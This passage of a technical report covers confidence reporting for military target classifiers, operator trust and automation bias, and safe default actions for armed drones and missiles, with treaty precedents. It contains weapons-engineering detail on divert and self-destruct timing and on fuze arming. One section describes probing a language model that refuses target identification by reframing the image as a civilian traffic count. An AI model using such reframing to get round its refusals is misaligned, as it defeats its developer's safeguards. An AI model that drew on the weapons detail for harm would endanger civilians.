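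The alternatives are included because people tend to accept whatever possibility they are asked about. In Friedman's survey, some officials judged a statement and others judged its opposite. The two average probabilities added up to 110 percent instead of 100. A report that mentions only "armored vehicle" can lead readers to make the same error.

The assumed base rate matters just as much. On the road where one vehicle in twenty is armored, correcting for the base rate lowers the 85 percent to 23 percent, so the correct US term for the same image changes from "very likely" to "unlikely."

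Testers also have to check whether the confidence rating helps predict accuracy. Suppose answers scored 0.85 are right 84 percent of the time when the rating is high but only 60 percent when it is low. The rating is informative, but the supplier should then correct the score to 0.60 for the low-rated answers instead of leaving the reader to discount it. The likelihood should reflect everything testers can measure, and the confidence rating should cover what they could not, such as performance at a viewing angle where nobody checked calibration.

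A system can still report a high score with a poor basis. "Armored vehicle, 0.99" with low confidence is as nonsensical as the invasion forecast, and a reader who confuses the two parts, as the analysts in the experiments did, may remember only the 0.99. The contract can prevent this by requiring that, when the confidence rating is low, the system withhold the label and score, mark the vehicle "unclassified" and give the reason.

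### Where a classifier differs from an analyst

At 600 detections an hour, nobody can read a two-part report on each one. If reading one took 10 seconds, an hour's reports would take 100 minutes. The system should log every report but show the full version only for vehicles that someone is considering for a strike. It should also show a count of vehicles with each rating.

The large number of detections is also an advantage, because it lets a buyer hold a classifier to a stricter standard than any intelligence agency could apply to its analysts. Friedman cites a study of US estimates on nuclear proliferation that had only 199 judgments to score, and the aircraft makes that many detections in 20 minutes.

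No analyst is responsible for a classifier's judgment, though. Kent wanted each key judgment to be "unmistakably ours", and a reader who doubts an analyst can ask what the judgment is based on. The classifier cannot answer that, and its rating of "moderate" comes from a rule that someone wrote months earlier. The contract should divide responsibility for the judgment, perhaps making the supplier responsible for the score, the test organization for the rating rules, and the commander's staff for the base rate. Each report should record which version of the rules produced it, so that investigators can reconstruct it after a mistake.

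Words can also hide miscalibration. If a classifier scores answers 0.94 but is right 81 percent of the time, both figures are "very likely" on the US scale. The 13-point gap would fail the aircraft's calibration test, but a test based on words would not detect it. The NATO term "likely" could hide a gap of almost 30 points. Words also merge scores that the contract treats differently. Both 0.95 and 0.99 are "almost certain", although a score of 0.95 implies five times as many errors. Acceptance tests should therefore use the numbers, even if operators see words.

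### Language models that state their own confidence

A program may also use a language model to write such reports or answer questions about them. The model can state its confidence as a number or a word, but it produces that statement the same way it produces the rest of its answer, so the stated confidence may not match the model's accuracy. The image-and-text models mentioned earlier, for example, were overconfident.

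Developers can instead estimate confidence from how often a model repeats its answer. Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, did this for models that search for documents in several steps before answering. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the question normally, and the software stores the answer and the steps that led to it.
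2. The software reruns the process with one change. It may reword a search query, tell the model to treat the documents found so far as unhelpful, or make it check its final answer.
3. After *B* reruns, the confidence score is the share of them that gave the original answer.

If seven of ten reruns give the original answer, the score is 0.7. Across five systems and three sets of questions, the average AUROC was 82 percent, meaning that a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one about 82 percent of the time. Using the scores to decide when a model should answer "I don't know" gave results about 5 percent better than earlier methods.

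AUROC measures only the order of the scores, so it does not show that answers scored 0.7 are right 70 percent of the time. The method needed about three reruns on average, and three reruns can produce only four scores: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. That may be enough to decide which answers to check, but not to distinguish "very likely" from "almost certain". Agreement between reruns can also be misleading, because if the only document about a village is two years old, every rerun may repeat the same outdated answer.

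Testers can check a model's probability words the way they check scores. If a model calls 400 statements "likely" and 192 of them turn out to be true, the rate is 48 percent, below the US range of 55 to 80 percent. A single answer can't be checked this way. When the former analyst in The Cipher Brief asked ChatGPT about a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine, it answered "possible", defined as 30 to 50 percent, which no single outcome could confirm or refute. Testers can also use Friedman's check, which is to ask for the probability of a statement and, in a fresh session, of its opposite. If the two answers often add up to much more than 100 percent, testers can tell that the numbers are unreliable without knowing which statements are true.

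A language model should not supply the confidence rating either, because the models Liu and colleagues tested often misidentified the source of their uncertainty. The rating should come from the fixed rules and the test records, and the model can at most put it into words.

### Declining when unsure and refusing on policy grounds

A language model may also decline for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. For example, if its developer trained it not to help identify targets, it may refuse to label a clear image of an armored vehicle. In the log, this refusal can look the same as abstention on a blurred image.

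Declining out of uncertainty and refusing on policy grounds affect the error rate differently. Suppose a model would mislabel 60 of 600 images. If it declines the 60 it is least sure about, and 24 of those would have been errors, the error rate on the other 540 falls to 6.7 percent. If it instead refuses 60 images on policy grounds, and these are no harder than the rest, it avoids only about 6 errors and the rate stays at 10 percent. Coverage is 90 percent in both cases. Policy refusals may also mainly affect images of armored vehicles, which the patrol is looking for.

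The remedies also differ, because a closer pass may resolve the blur but will not change a policy. The contract should require separate codes for "unsure" and "not permitted", and testers should check the codes, since a model may give the wrong reason. They can show it a sharper image of the same vehicle, then ask about the original image as part of a civilian traffic count. If the model answers only with the sharper image, it was probably unsure. If it answers only when the purpose changes, it was probably following a policy, and the program needs a different model or a person for that task.

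## Designing confidence displays that improve operators' decisions

A calibrated score helps the aircraft's mission only if it leads the operator to approve fewer wrong strikes or find more armored vehicles. Experiments on this have given mixed results. Changing confidence information helped pilots in a flight simulator, made no measurable difference to students steering a simulated ship, and made soldiers less careful about calling distant figures enemies.

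### Automation bias and calibrated trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms: errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, in which the operator follows wrong advice. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment. The paper's example is the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

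An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. The simplest way to measure this is to ask operators how often the system is right and compare their answers with its actual accuracy. An operator who believes that 95 percent of labels are right when only 80 percent are trusts the system too much. But stated trust predicts behavior poorly. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a correlation of 0.45 between people's rated trust in an aid and how often they followed it, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20 percent of the variation in how often people followed the aid.

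Testers can also count how often people follow wrong advice. That count includes mistakes people would have made on their own, so Kahn and colleagues recorded each person's first answer before giving any advice. They counted automation bias only when a person switched to wrong advice from an AI in a round where the picture was clear enough to check the advice.

A third approach comes from signal detection theory. Let *H* be the share of armored vehicles for which the operator approves a strike, and *F* the share of other vehicles. The function *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

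*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

ln *β* = (*z*(*F*)² − *z*(*H*)²) / 2

Here *d*′ is sensitivity, or how well the operator tells the two groups apart, and *β* is response bias, or how cautious the operator is. An operator with a *β* of 5 approves a strike only if what is on the screen is at least five times as likely to come from an armored vehicle as from something else.

The best *β* depends on the label's reliability. Suppose a wrong strike is 20 times as harmful as a missed armored vehicle. If the label "armored vehicle" is right 80 percent of the time, the odds that it is right are 4 to 1. The best *β* is then 20/4 = 5, so the operator should approve a strike only if what they see in the image is at least five times as likely for an armored vehicle as for another object. If the label is right 95 percent of the time, the best *β* is about 1. An operator who sees the 80 percent label and approves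 strikes on 80 percent of the armored vehicles and 4 percent of the other objects has a *β* of about 3.2, which means they rely too much on the label. The calculation assumes that the operator and the classifier make unrelated errors. If both use the same blurred crop, the operator should set *β* even higher.

### Pilots in icing conditions

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid for detecting and handling ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other fifteen also saw continual updates of its confidence in its current performance. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first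 response when it did not work.

This is good evidence for showing confidence case by case, because the participants were professional pilots and the study measured stalls rather than opinions. But the pilots could watch how the aircraft responded and correct a mistake, which an operator who approves a strike cannot do once the weapon has left the aircraft.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an earlier icing experiment with 27 pilots in three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a display that showed the icing condition, and one had a display that showed what action to take. Accurate information from either display helped, but pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, particularly when the display showed what action to take. On the aircraft, a display that reads "armored vehicle, 0.85" is therefore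 safer than one that reads "recommend strike".

### Soldiers and rifle-mounted aids

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarizes Canadian experiments on a device that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. A unit on the rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. The device can identify friends but not enemies, because a person who returns no reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken.

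Wang, Jamieson and Hollands found that participants struggled to estimate how reliable this feedback was. Telling them the true figure led to appropriate trust and reliance, which the researchers judged by comparing each person's response bias with the best possible one. Neyedli and colleagues later compared ways of displaying reliability. A symbol that faded as reliability fell increased sensitivity, and people relied on the device more appropriately when one display element showed both the identification and its reliability.

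In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), displaying uncertainty did not clearly help active-duty soldiers tell friends from enemies in virtual reality. A figure in camouflage walked toward each soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. The soldiers saw a plain box around the figure, or the box with a threat estimate above it, drawn either as a bar or as ten dots. Results from 29 soldiers showed little evidence that either version of the estimate changed the overall error rate.

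The estimates did change how careful the soldiers were with distant figures. When the camouflage was unambiguous, 18 percent of the soldiers' "enemy" answers and 38 percent of their "friendly" answers were wrong with only the box, compared with 33 and 37 percent with the dots. The margins of error are wide, but the soldiers seem to have lost their usual caution about calling someone an enemy. Gardony and colleagues interpret this as greater trust in the estimate when the figure was hard to see. That is worrying because the software made the estimate least accurate at long range, where the soldiers relied on it most.

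### Cadets, civilians and students

Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile in 7 or 10 seconds, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from nine countries. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested or still being tested. This "high" or "low" confidence referred to the adviser's testing and training, not to the identification of each aircraft.

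Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases after "high confidence" advice and 4.6 percent after "low confidence" advice, while civilians changed theirs in 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than civilians and have better calibrated trust.

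Military education is one possible reason, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than chance, so the cadets had less need to change their answers. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random, regardless of the description. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but a false claim of extensive testing would have influenced them as much as a true one.

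Pharmer and colleagues had 56 psychology students steer a ship away from collisions in an online task with the help of an aid. Half of the students saw the aid's confidence for each case as a percentage.

| | With confidence | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct turn advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong turn advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Average trust, on a 10-point scale | 7.24 | 8.10 |

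None of these differences was statistically significant, and the ships passed each other no more safely. This was partly because the displayed confidence was badly calibrated. The aid displayed 75 to 80 percent on the easiest problems, where it was always right, and 65 to 69 percent on the hardest, where it was right 59 percent of the time. A student who saw the score fall from 78 to 67 could hardly guess that the error rate had risen from zero to 41 percent. Students in both groups already followed the aid less on harder problems, so the display may have added little to what they could see for themselves. The result is evidence against badly calibrated scores in a narrow range, but only weak evidence against calibrated ones.

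### Choosing what the operator sees

A numerical confidence level is exact, testers can check it, and readers understand it better than a verbal one, but it takes time to read. DST Group, Australia's defense research organization, reports that people did worse at a target identification task when they saw a symbol with written confidence than when they saw the symbol alone, perhaps because of information overload. Verbal confidence levels are useful mainly in reports to a headquarters that already uses a fixed vocabulary.

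A category is quicker to read than a numerical score. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025), an image classifier displayed only whether it needed assistance, and participants had five seconds to decide whether to step in. Categories suit a referral, where the operator only has to decide whether to look, but they are less suitable for a strike because they group a score just above the threshold with one of 0.99.

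A graphical display can show confidence where the operator is already looking, as Neyedli's fading symbol did. But if the aircraft's map fades every uncertain symbol, the symbol for a probable civilian car next to the target also becomes harder to see. The display could fade only the symbol's fill and keep its outline bright.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) compared permanent probability labels on a military map with dots that showed the probability only when users pointed at them. Users understood the situation best with the labels, though the sample was small. Permanent scores also let operators adjust during a mission, which Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, consider necessary when a system's performance fluctuates. Showing confidence only when it falls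 below a threshold reduces clutter, but operators may take the lack of a warning as assurance and make errors of omission. A reasonable compromise is to show a confidence symbol on every vehicle and automatically add a number beside any vehicle the operator is considering for a strike.

One score is simpler than separate warnings for ambiguous and unknown objects, but it doesn't show the operator whether a closer pass is likely to help. None of these experiments compared the two designs. The rifle-mounted device shows that "unknown" without an explanation is dangerous, because a frightened soldier could read it as "enemy" even though it also covers friends. The aircraft's warnings should therefore give the reason in a few words, such as "unlike anything in the training data".

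The operator can also judge the image before seeing the classifier's answer. This keeps the two judgments separate and gives testers a record of when the operator changed an answer after seeing the classifier's. However, people may stick to their first answer and ignore good advice. The procedure also takes longer. If the second step adds 5 seconds to the usual 20, the operator can judge 144 images an hour instead of 180. The aircraft could use this procedure only for possible strikes. For referred images, it can hide the scores until the operator has answered.

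### How a display fails

Operators ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. In the calibration test that produced an expected calibration error of 3.3 points, 40 percent of answers had confidence scores below 0.9, and 72 percent of those were right, so most warnings would be needless if the display flagged them all. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would only reduce the needless share to 58 percent. As operators start to ignore warnings, a smaller share of the warnings in test records lead to a closer pass or a changed decision, and eventually operators approve strikes as often with a warning as without one.

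Operators can also come to treat a threshold as permission to fire. If the score turns green at 0.95, an operator may stop examining the image once the score is green. Commanders can encourage this by accepting a confidence level in advance. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reporting, write that Israel's use of Lavender, which generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. If operators are treating the threshold this way, approvals in the records will jump at the threshold and the time spent on each image will drop sharply. Testers can confirm it by showing clear pictures of buses labeled "armored vehicle", with a score of 0.85 for some operators and 0.95 for others. If approvals are higher at 0.95, operators are relying on the color instead of examining the picture.

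False precision is easier to prevent. A display of "91.3 percent" suggests that 91.3 differs meaningfully from 89.8, although the calibration test allows errors several times larger than that gap. The aircraft's six fixed scores avoid this, but correcting them for the base rate can bring the decimals back. The display should therefore round the corrected score to the nearest 5 percent, except near 0 and 100. To check an existing display, testers can show operators the same image with scores 2 points apart. Operators who often change their decisions are reacting to a difference that the test data cannot support.

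### A requirement for operator and system together

Acceptance tests should measure decisions and not whether operators like the display. DST Group warns that users' satisfaction with information products does not necessarily go with better awareness of the situation. The numbers in this requirement are placeholders:

> Sixty trained operators who took no part in the design shall each decide whether to approve strikes on 500 vehicles that the classifier has labeled "armored vehicle", with 20 seconds for each. Twenty-five of the 500 shall not be armored vehicles. Testers shall randomly assign half the operators to see the label with its confidence display and half to see the label alone. The operators with the display shall approve strikes on a smaller share of the wrongly labeled vehicles than the label-only group, with 95 percent confidence, and on no more than 20 percent of them. Their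 approval rate for armored vehicles shall be no more than 5 percentage points lower than the label-only group's, also with 95 percent confidence.

The last sentence means a display cannot pass just by making operators refuse nearly everything. The wrong labels should keep the scores the classifier gave them, because the display can help only if errors tend to score lower than correct labels.

The group size needed depends on how much operators differ. Suppose operators approve 30 percent of the wrong labels without the display and 20 percent with it, and individual operators' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. If each operator sees only 25 wrong labels, chance raises the standard deviation of their measured rates to about 13 points. A trial with thirty operators per group then has about a 90 percent chance of demonstrating the improvement, compared with just over 75 percent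 for twenty. Twenty per group would be enough if each operator saw 100 wrong labels. But at a realistic error rate of 5 percent, each operator would have to review 2,000 images, which would take 11 hours instead of less than three. Raising the error rate to save time would teach operators to distrust the labels.

The icing experiments suggest adding a third group of operators who see neither label nor score. If this group does better than the others on wrongly labeled vehicles, the buyer can measure how much harm the wrong labels cause and compare it with how much the correct labels help.

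### Telling users what evidence stands behind the system

Operators also need to know how well the whole system has been tested. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating this evidence in five areas. Level 1 means that developers have not addressed the area, level 2 that they have taken basic steps, level 3 that their analysis is systematic, and level 4 that it is comprehensive and accounts for the system's users. Each rating applies to one system and one task, so the aircraft's classifier would need a new rating for a different use, such as counting refugees' vehicles.

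| Area | Main demands of level 3 | Possible evidence for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Systematic tests on the actual task, with a measure of uncertainty | The calibration test |
| Bias and robustness | Several kinds measured, and users told when not to rely on the system | Results in haze, new terrain and steeper views |
| Transparency | Users have a roughly correct idea of how the system works | Operators predict its answers on new images |
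| Safety and security | Tests by a team that tries to misuse or deceive it | The independent team's search for confident errors |
| Usability | Established usability tests, full training and documentation | Trials of the display and the operators' course |

For performance, level 4 also requires measuring how well users do their own task with the system, and the sixty-operator test would measure this. Steinmetz and colleagues regard level 4 as an aspiration for most systems and expect the right target to vary with the task.

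The model gives a buyer a short list of missing evidence, but its wording is too vague for a contract because two assessors could disagree about whether developers had measured "all known relevant dimensions" of bias. Steinmetz and colleagues demonstrate the model on two system-task pairs, but the demonstration does not show that users who see the ratings make better decisions.

A high rating for performance means that testers know the system's accuracy well, even if that accuracy is low. For example, a classifier could get a high rating if thorough tests showed that it was right 60 percent of the time. The cadets gave more weight to any adviser described as well tested, so a briefing that gives operators the rating should also give them the measured error rate.

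## Defining a safe state for each phase of a weapon's mission

When the link to the operator is down, or a missile loses its target seconds before impact, the weapon has to do what its designers chose in advance. They need to choose this action separately for each phase of the mission, because an action that protects people in one phase can kill them in another.

### Why a weapon cannot simply stop

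An armed aircraft that calls off a strike still has a weapon to dispose of. In July 2013, two US Marine Corps Harriers could not drop their bombs on an Australian training range because boats were in the area. The aircraft were low on fuel and could not land with the bombs aboard, so they dropped four of them, unarmed, in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park.

A missile already in flight is harder to make safe. Suppose the patrol aircraft's weapon is a 20-kilogram missile that flies at 250 meters a second. If the missile disarms its warhead, it still hits the ground with as much energy as a 1,250-kilogram car at 114 kilometers an hour, and it leaves explosives behind.

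Holding fire can also lead to deaths. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, an automatic gun built to shoot down such missiles, but it was on standby and did not fire.

### Choosing a default action

Designers can work through the mission in four steps:

1. Divide the mission into phases. Each should begin with an event the system can sense, such as the wheels leaving the ground or the missile leaving its rack.
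2. For each phase, list the actions that are still possible. The full list is to hold fire, loiter, return, divert, disarm, self-destruct or continue.
3. Judge the harm each action could do to civilians, to the weapon's own side and to the mission.
4. Choose a default action and a second choice for when the default is impossible.

Suppose the missile is 10 seconds from impact and its seeker, the sensor in its nose, has lost the approved vehicle. The missile can no longer hold fire, loiter or return.

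| Action | Civilians | Own forces | Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue to the last known position | High risk to anyone now there | Low risk | Small chance of a hit |
| Divert to an empty field and explode there | Low risk if the field is still empty | Low risk | Target escapes |
| Disarm and fall | Some risk from the impact and the unexploded warhead | The enemy may recover the warhead | Target escapes |
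| Self-destruct in the air | Some risk from falling fragments | Low risk | Target escapes |

Diverting is the best default here, and self-destruction is the second choice. It is better to first rule out actions that are too dangerous to civilians, and then compare the rest by their effects on own forces and the mission. Adding up scores for all three kinds of harm would let a valuable enough target outweigh almost any danger to civilians.

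### How late a strike can be called off

A missile needs time to divert. If it can accelerate sideways at *a* meters per second squared, it moves about ½*at*² meters off its path in *t* seconds. At 20 meters per second squared, it can move 1,000 meters with 10 seconds left, 250 with 5 and 40 with 2. To reach a field 200 meters from the vehicle, it has to start turning at least 4.5 seconds before impact.

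Self-destruction remains possible for longer. One second before impact, the missile is still 250 meters from the vehicle. But if it is diving at 10 degrees, it is only 43 meters above the ground, and fragments could hit anyone below. The operator therefore has to check the target, the empty field and the ground under the last stretch of the missile's path before approving a strike.

### The aircraft from launch to impact

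The missile takes 20 seconds to reach a vehicle 5 kilometers away, and its fuze, the device that sets off the warhead, arms 2 seconds after release. These choices would suit the invented aircraft:

| Phase | Default | Second choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the runway | Stop with the weapon locked | Shut off the engine | The ground crew is close |
| Climb after takeoff | Lock the weapon and fly to a holding point over empty land | Land in a field chosen before the flight | The base is below, and the tanks are full |
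| Patrol, with or without an approval | Cancel any approval, lock the weapon and circle for 10 minutes | Fly to the recovery point | The operator can approve again |
| First 2 seconds after release | Steer the missile to the empty field | Keep the fuze unarmed and let the missile fall | An explosion could hit the aircraft |
| From 2 to 15 seconds after release | Steer to the empty field and explode there | Self-destruct in the air | The missile can still reach the field |
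| Last 5 seconds | Self-destruct in the air | Disarm the fuze | The field is out of reach |
| Return with an unused weapon | Land with the weapon locked, away from people | Drop it unarmed in a marked area | A crash could set off the warhead |

Before release, a lost link alone triggers the default. After release, the default takes effect if the seeker loses the vehicle, the vehicle leaves the approved area or the operator calls off the strike.

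A missile that has permanently disarmed its fuze can no longer destroy itself, so disarming has to come last. If the aircraft's computer restarts in flight and loses track of the phase, it should lock the weapon and read a switch on the rack to check whether the missile is still there.

### A ship under missile attack

A ship's missile defense shows how the default can change. Suppose a missile flying at 300 meters a second appears 15 kilometers away. It will hit in 50 seconds, and a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometers has only the last 5 seconds to stop it. If the gun's link to the command center fails during those seconds, holding fire could lead to dozens of deaths.

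Firing can also kill the wrong people, as when the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner and 290 people died. Suppose an unidentified object is an airliner with probability *p* and otherwise a missile. If the ship holds fire, a missile has a 50 percent chance of hitting it and killing 37 sailors, the number who died on the Stark. If the ship fires, it always hits. The expected deaths are then 18.5(1 − *p*) if the ship holds fire and 290*p* if it fires. The two are equal when *p* is about 6 percent, so by this crude count the ship should hold fire above that figure and fire below it.

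An object flying at 300 meters a second just above the waves is almost certainly not an airliner, so *p* is far below 6 percent. The ship can therefore keep firing on its own by default, but only at objects within narrow limits of speed, height and direction. For anything else, it should hold fire, launch decoys and alert the crew.

The Department of Defense makes a similar distinction in Directive 3000.09, which exempts operator-supervised systems from senior review when they defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) allows that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean but opposes them in close ground combat. Ramos led a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009 and authorized fire on the wrong location, which wounded two Rangers.

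Even at sea, the default has to change with the phase. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down a US aircraft towing a practice target. The crew ejected and survived. The ship should hold fire by default when it is in port or when friendly aircraft are inside the gun's range.

### Rules for mines, torpedoes and submunitions

States agreed on safe states for weapons long before they had computers. The 1907 Hague Convention VIII, which the US State Department reprints in its historical records, covers weapons that nobody can recall:

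- An unanchored contact mine has to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it.
- An anchored contact mine has to become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- A torpedo has to become harmless if it misses.

Each rule specifies a trigger and a result that an engineer can test. The triggers also closely resemble what can go wrong with the aircraft, which can lose its link, leave its assigned area or fire a missile that misses.

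The convention has been weak as law. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that it excludes modern influence mines, which explode without contact. The article still finds that the convention influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as binding.

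The 1996 *Amended Protocol II* to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires mines to meet the standards in its technical annex. *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a summary by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), lists self-destruction and self-deactivation among the annex's subjects. For anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, no more than 10 percent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must then deactivate the rest, for example when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 mines still works as a mine after 120 days.

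If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days but only 10 after 120 days. The backup may therefore fail in at most 1 percent of the mines that did not destroy themselves (10 of 1,000).

Using two mechanisms also requires fewer test trials. Proving a combined failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence takes 2,995 trials without a failure. If the two mechanisms fail independently, testers can instead prove the 10 percent limit with 36 failure-free trials and the 1 percent limit with 368, for a total of 404. These figures use 97.5 percent confidence for each limit, which gives at least 95 percent confidence that both hold.

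A battery that runs down is an especially good backup for deactivating a mine because it does not need a working computer or a radio signal. The aircraft's missile should work the same way, so that a loss of power before arming leaves the fuze safe. A deactivated mine still contains explosives, though, and someone has to remove it.

The protocol (copy held by the National Security Archive) also bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device, which sets off the explosive when someone tries to move the mine, can still work after the mine itself has stopped working. Turning off a weapon's main function therefore does not by itself make the weapon safe.

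The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions has a similar rule for weapons that find their own targets. Its ban does not cover munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has one electronic mechanism to destroy itself and another to deactivate itself. This is probably the closest legal precedent for the aircraft's missile, because it combines automatic targeting with a required response when the weapon finds no target.

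### Fuzes and loitering munitions

The US military's fuze standard, MIL-STD-1316, protects the people who store, carry and launch a weapon. It requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent accidental arming and each released by a different physical condition. At least one must sense a condition that occurs only after the launch has begun. On the aircraft's missile, one feature could respond to the motor's acceleration and the other to the flow of air. A missile that falls off its rack on the runway would then stay unarmed. The standard also requires the fuze to delay arming until the weapon is a safe distance away.

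Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, the safety features must fail no more than once in a million cases. Proving that directly would take about 3 million trials without a failure, so engineers have to rely largely on testing and analyzing the parts separately. Two independent features that each fail once in 1,000 cases would together fail once in a million. A high confidence score from the classifier should never count as one of these features, because no realistic test could show that it is reliable enough.

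Loitering munitions, which circle over an area and then dive into a target, already have ways to call off an attack. AeroVironment's Switchblade 300 has a "wave-off" function that lets the operator abort a dive and choose again. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, which attacks radars, can break off its attack if the radar shuts down, and it destroys itself if it finds no radar before its flight ends.

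After a wave-off, the munition still has to come down somewhere. The Switchblade 300 can fly for only about 15 minutes and is not built to land for reuse. An operator who aborts after 14 minutes has about one minute left to find another target or a harmless place to crash. The requirement for such a munition should therefore specify an end point for every flight, and the operator's screen should show how much longer the munition can still reach it.

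### When the link is lost

An unarmed drone that loses its link usually hovers, lands or flies home, but these actions can fail. In 2010, a software fault stopped a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter from starting its programmed return, and it flew 37 kilometers off course into restricted airspace near Washington. A year earlier, the US Air Force lost control of a Reaper drone over Afghanistan, and a fighter shot it down before it could cross the border. Using another aircraft to bring down a drone is an expensive fallback, but planners can prepare for it.

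Some attack drones in Ukraine continue to the target if they lose the radio signal. The operator flies the drone by radio and marks a target on the video image. Software then steers the drone toward the marked object over the last few hundred meters, where jamming is heavy or the ground blocks the signal.

The main argument for letting a jammed drone continue is that more drones hit their targets. Bondar (2025), in the CSIS paper *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that autonomous navigation raised the hit rate from 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A jammed drone that does not continue may also crash with a live warhead, so stopping is not clearly safer for civilians. A person has chosen the target whether or not the drone continues.

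The argument against letting a drone continue its attack after it loses its link is that nobody can call off the attack if something changes. A drone flying at 20 meters a second needs 25 seconds to cover 500 meters. In that time, someone can walk 38 meters, enough to leave a house and reach the target. Soldiers may surrender, or the software may start following a different vehicle. Also, once the drone is allowed to fly 25 seconds without a link, designers under pressure from jamming may extend that to five minutes, and then let it search for a new target.

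Whether a missile should continue or abort when it loses its link depends heavily on how often operators call off strikes in those last seconds. Suppose they would stop 2 of every 100 missiles after release because a civilian has come close. If jamming cuts every link, continuing would complete 2 strikes that the operator would have stopped, while aborting would cancel 98 that the operator would have allowed. A commander may accept the 2 wrong strikes on an empty road but not next to a market, and could require an unjammed link before approving a strike near the market.

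For the aircraft, the case for continuing is strong only after release, when link loss by itself says nothing about whether the missile is following the right vehicle. The contract could therefore read:

> If the link fails after release, the missile shall continue only while its seeker tracks the approved vehicle without interruption and the vehicle stays inside the approved area. If either condition fails, or the operator calls off the strike, the missile shall begin the default action for that phase within 0.2 seconds. It shall never select another target. Testers shall show, with 95 percent confidence, that the missile breaks these rules in no more than 1 in 1,000 simulated releases on a test bench with the real seeker and flight computer.

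A slower weapon also needs a limit on how long it may continue without a link. The missile's 20-second flight sets that limit already.

### Deactivation in the 2026 treaty talks

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is a draft from a group of government experts who discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW. It lists measures that states "should" take to ensure human judgment and control. One is to make sure these weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" have a mechanism to self-destruct, self-deactivate or self-neutralize. Others would limit the area and duration of an operation and the number of engagements.

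The "and/or" leaves large gaps. A weapon that an operator can deactivate only by radio would satisfy the clause, even though jamming would block the command. So would a munition that destroys itself after an hour but that nobody can call off sooner. The clause does not set a time limit for "timely" or specify where a weapon may destroy itself. A buyer can use it as a checklist but needs the phase table to turn it into a requirement.

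The clause was also provisional, since the group had agreed that no clause was final until the whole text was. The group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, and a program that wants to cite a deactivation clause should use the wording in that report. The final text is weaker in several related places. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine 한겨레21, reports that the final text dropped the limit on engagements and a clause against the weapon substantially changing its target or mission settings without human approval.

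States also disagree about how much control the text requires. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day's session, Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control over a weapon "at every phase of its use". That position is compatible with a missile that continues after losing its link, but it does not specify which phases do need control.

According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the final report's description of an autonomous weapon covers weapons and technological components "operating together" and depends on what the combination can do. A duty to deactivate "the system" would then be unclear for a network. One sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, and these roles can change during a battle. Switching off one sensor might only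 cause another to take its place, so a requirement should specify which part must stop and what the others do next.

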